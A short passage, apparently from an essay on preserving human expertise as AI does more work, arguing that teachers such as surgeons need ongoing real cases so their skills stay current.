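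The teachers would also need to do real work. A surgeon who only demonstrated operations from 2026 would, by 2056, be teaching methods that no longer suited the available drugs and equipment. Hospitals could give the teachers a regular share of new and difficult cases so their skills keep up with the work AI is doing.
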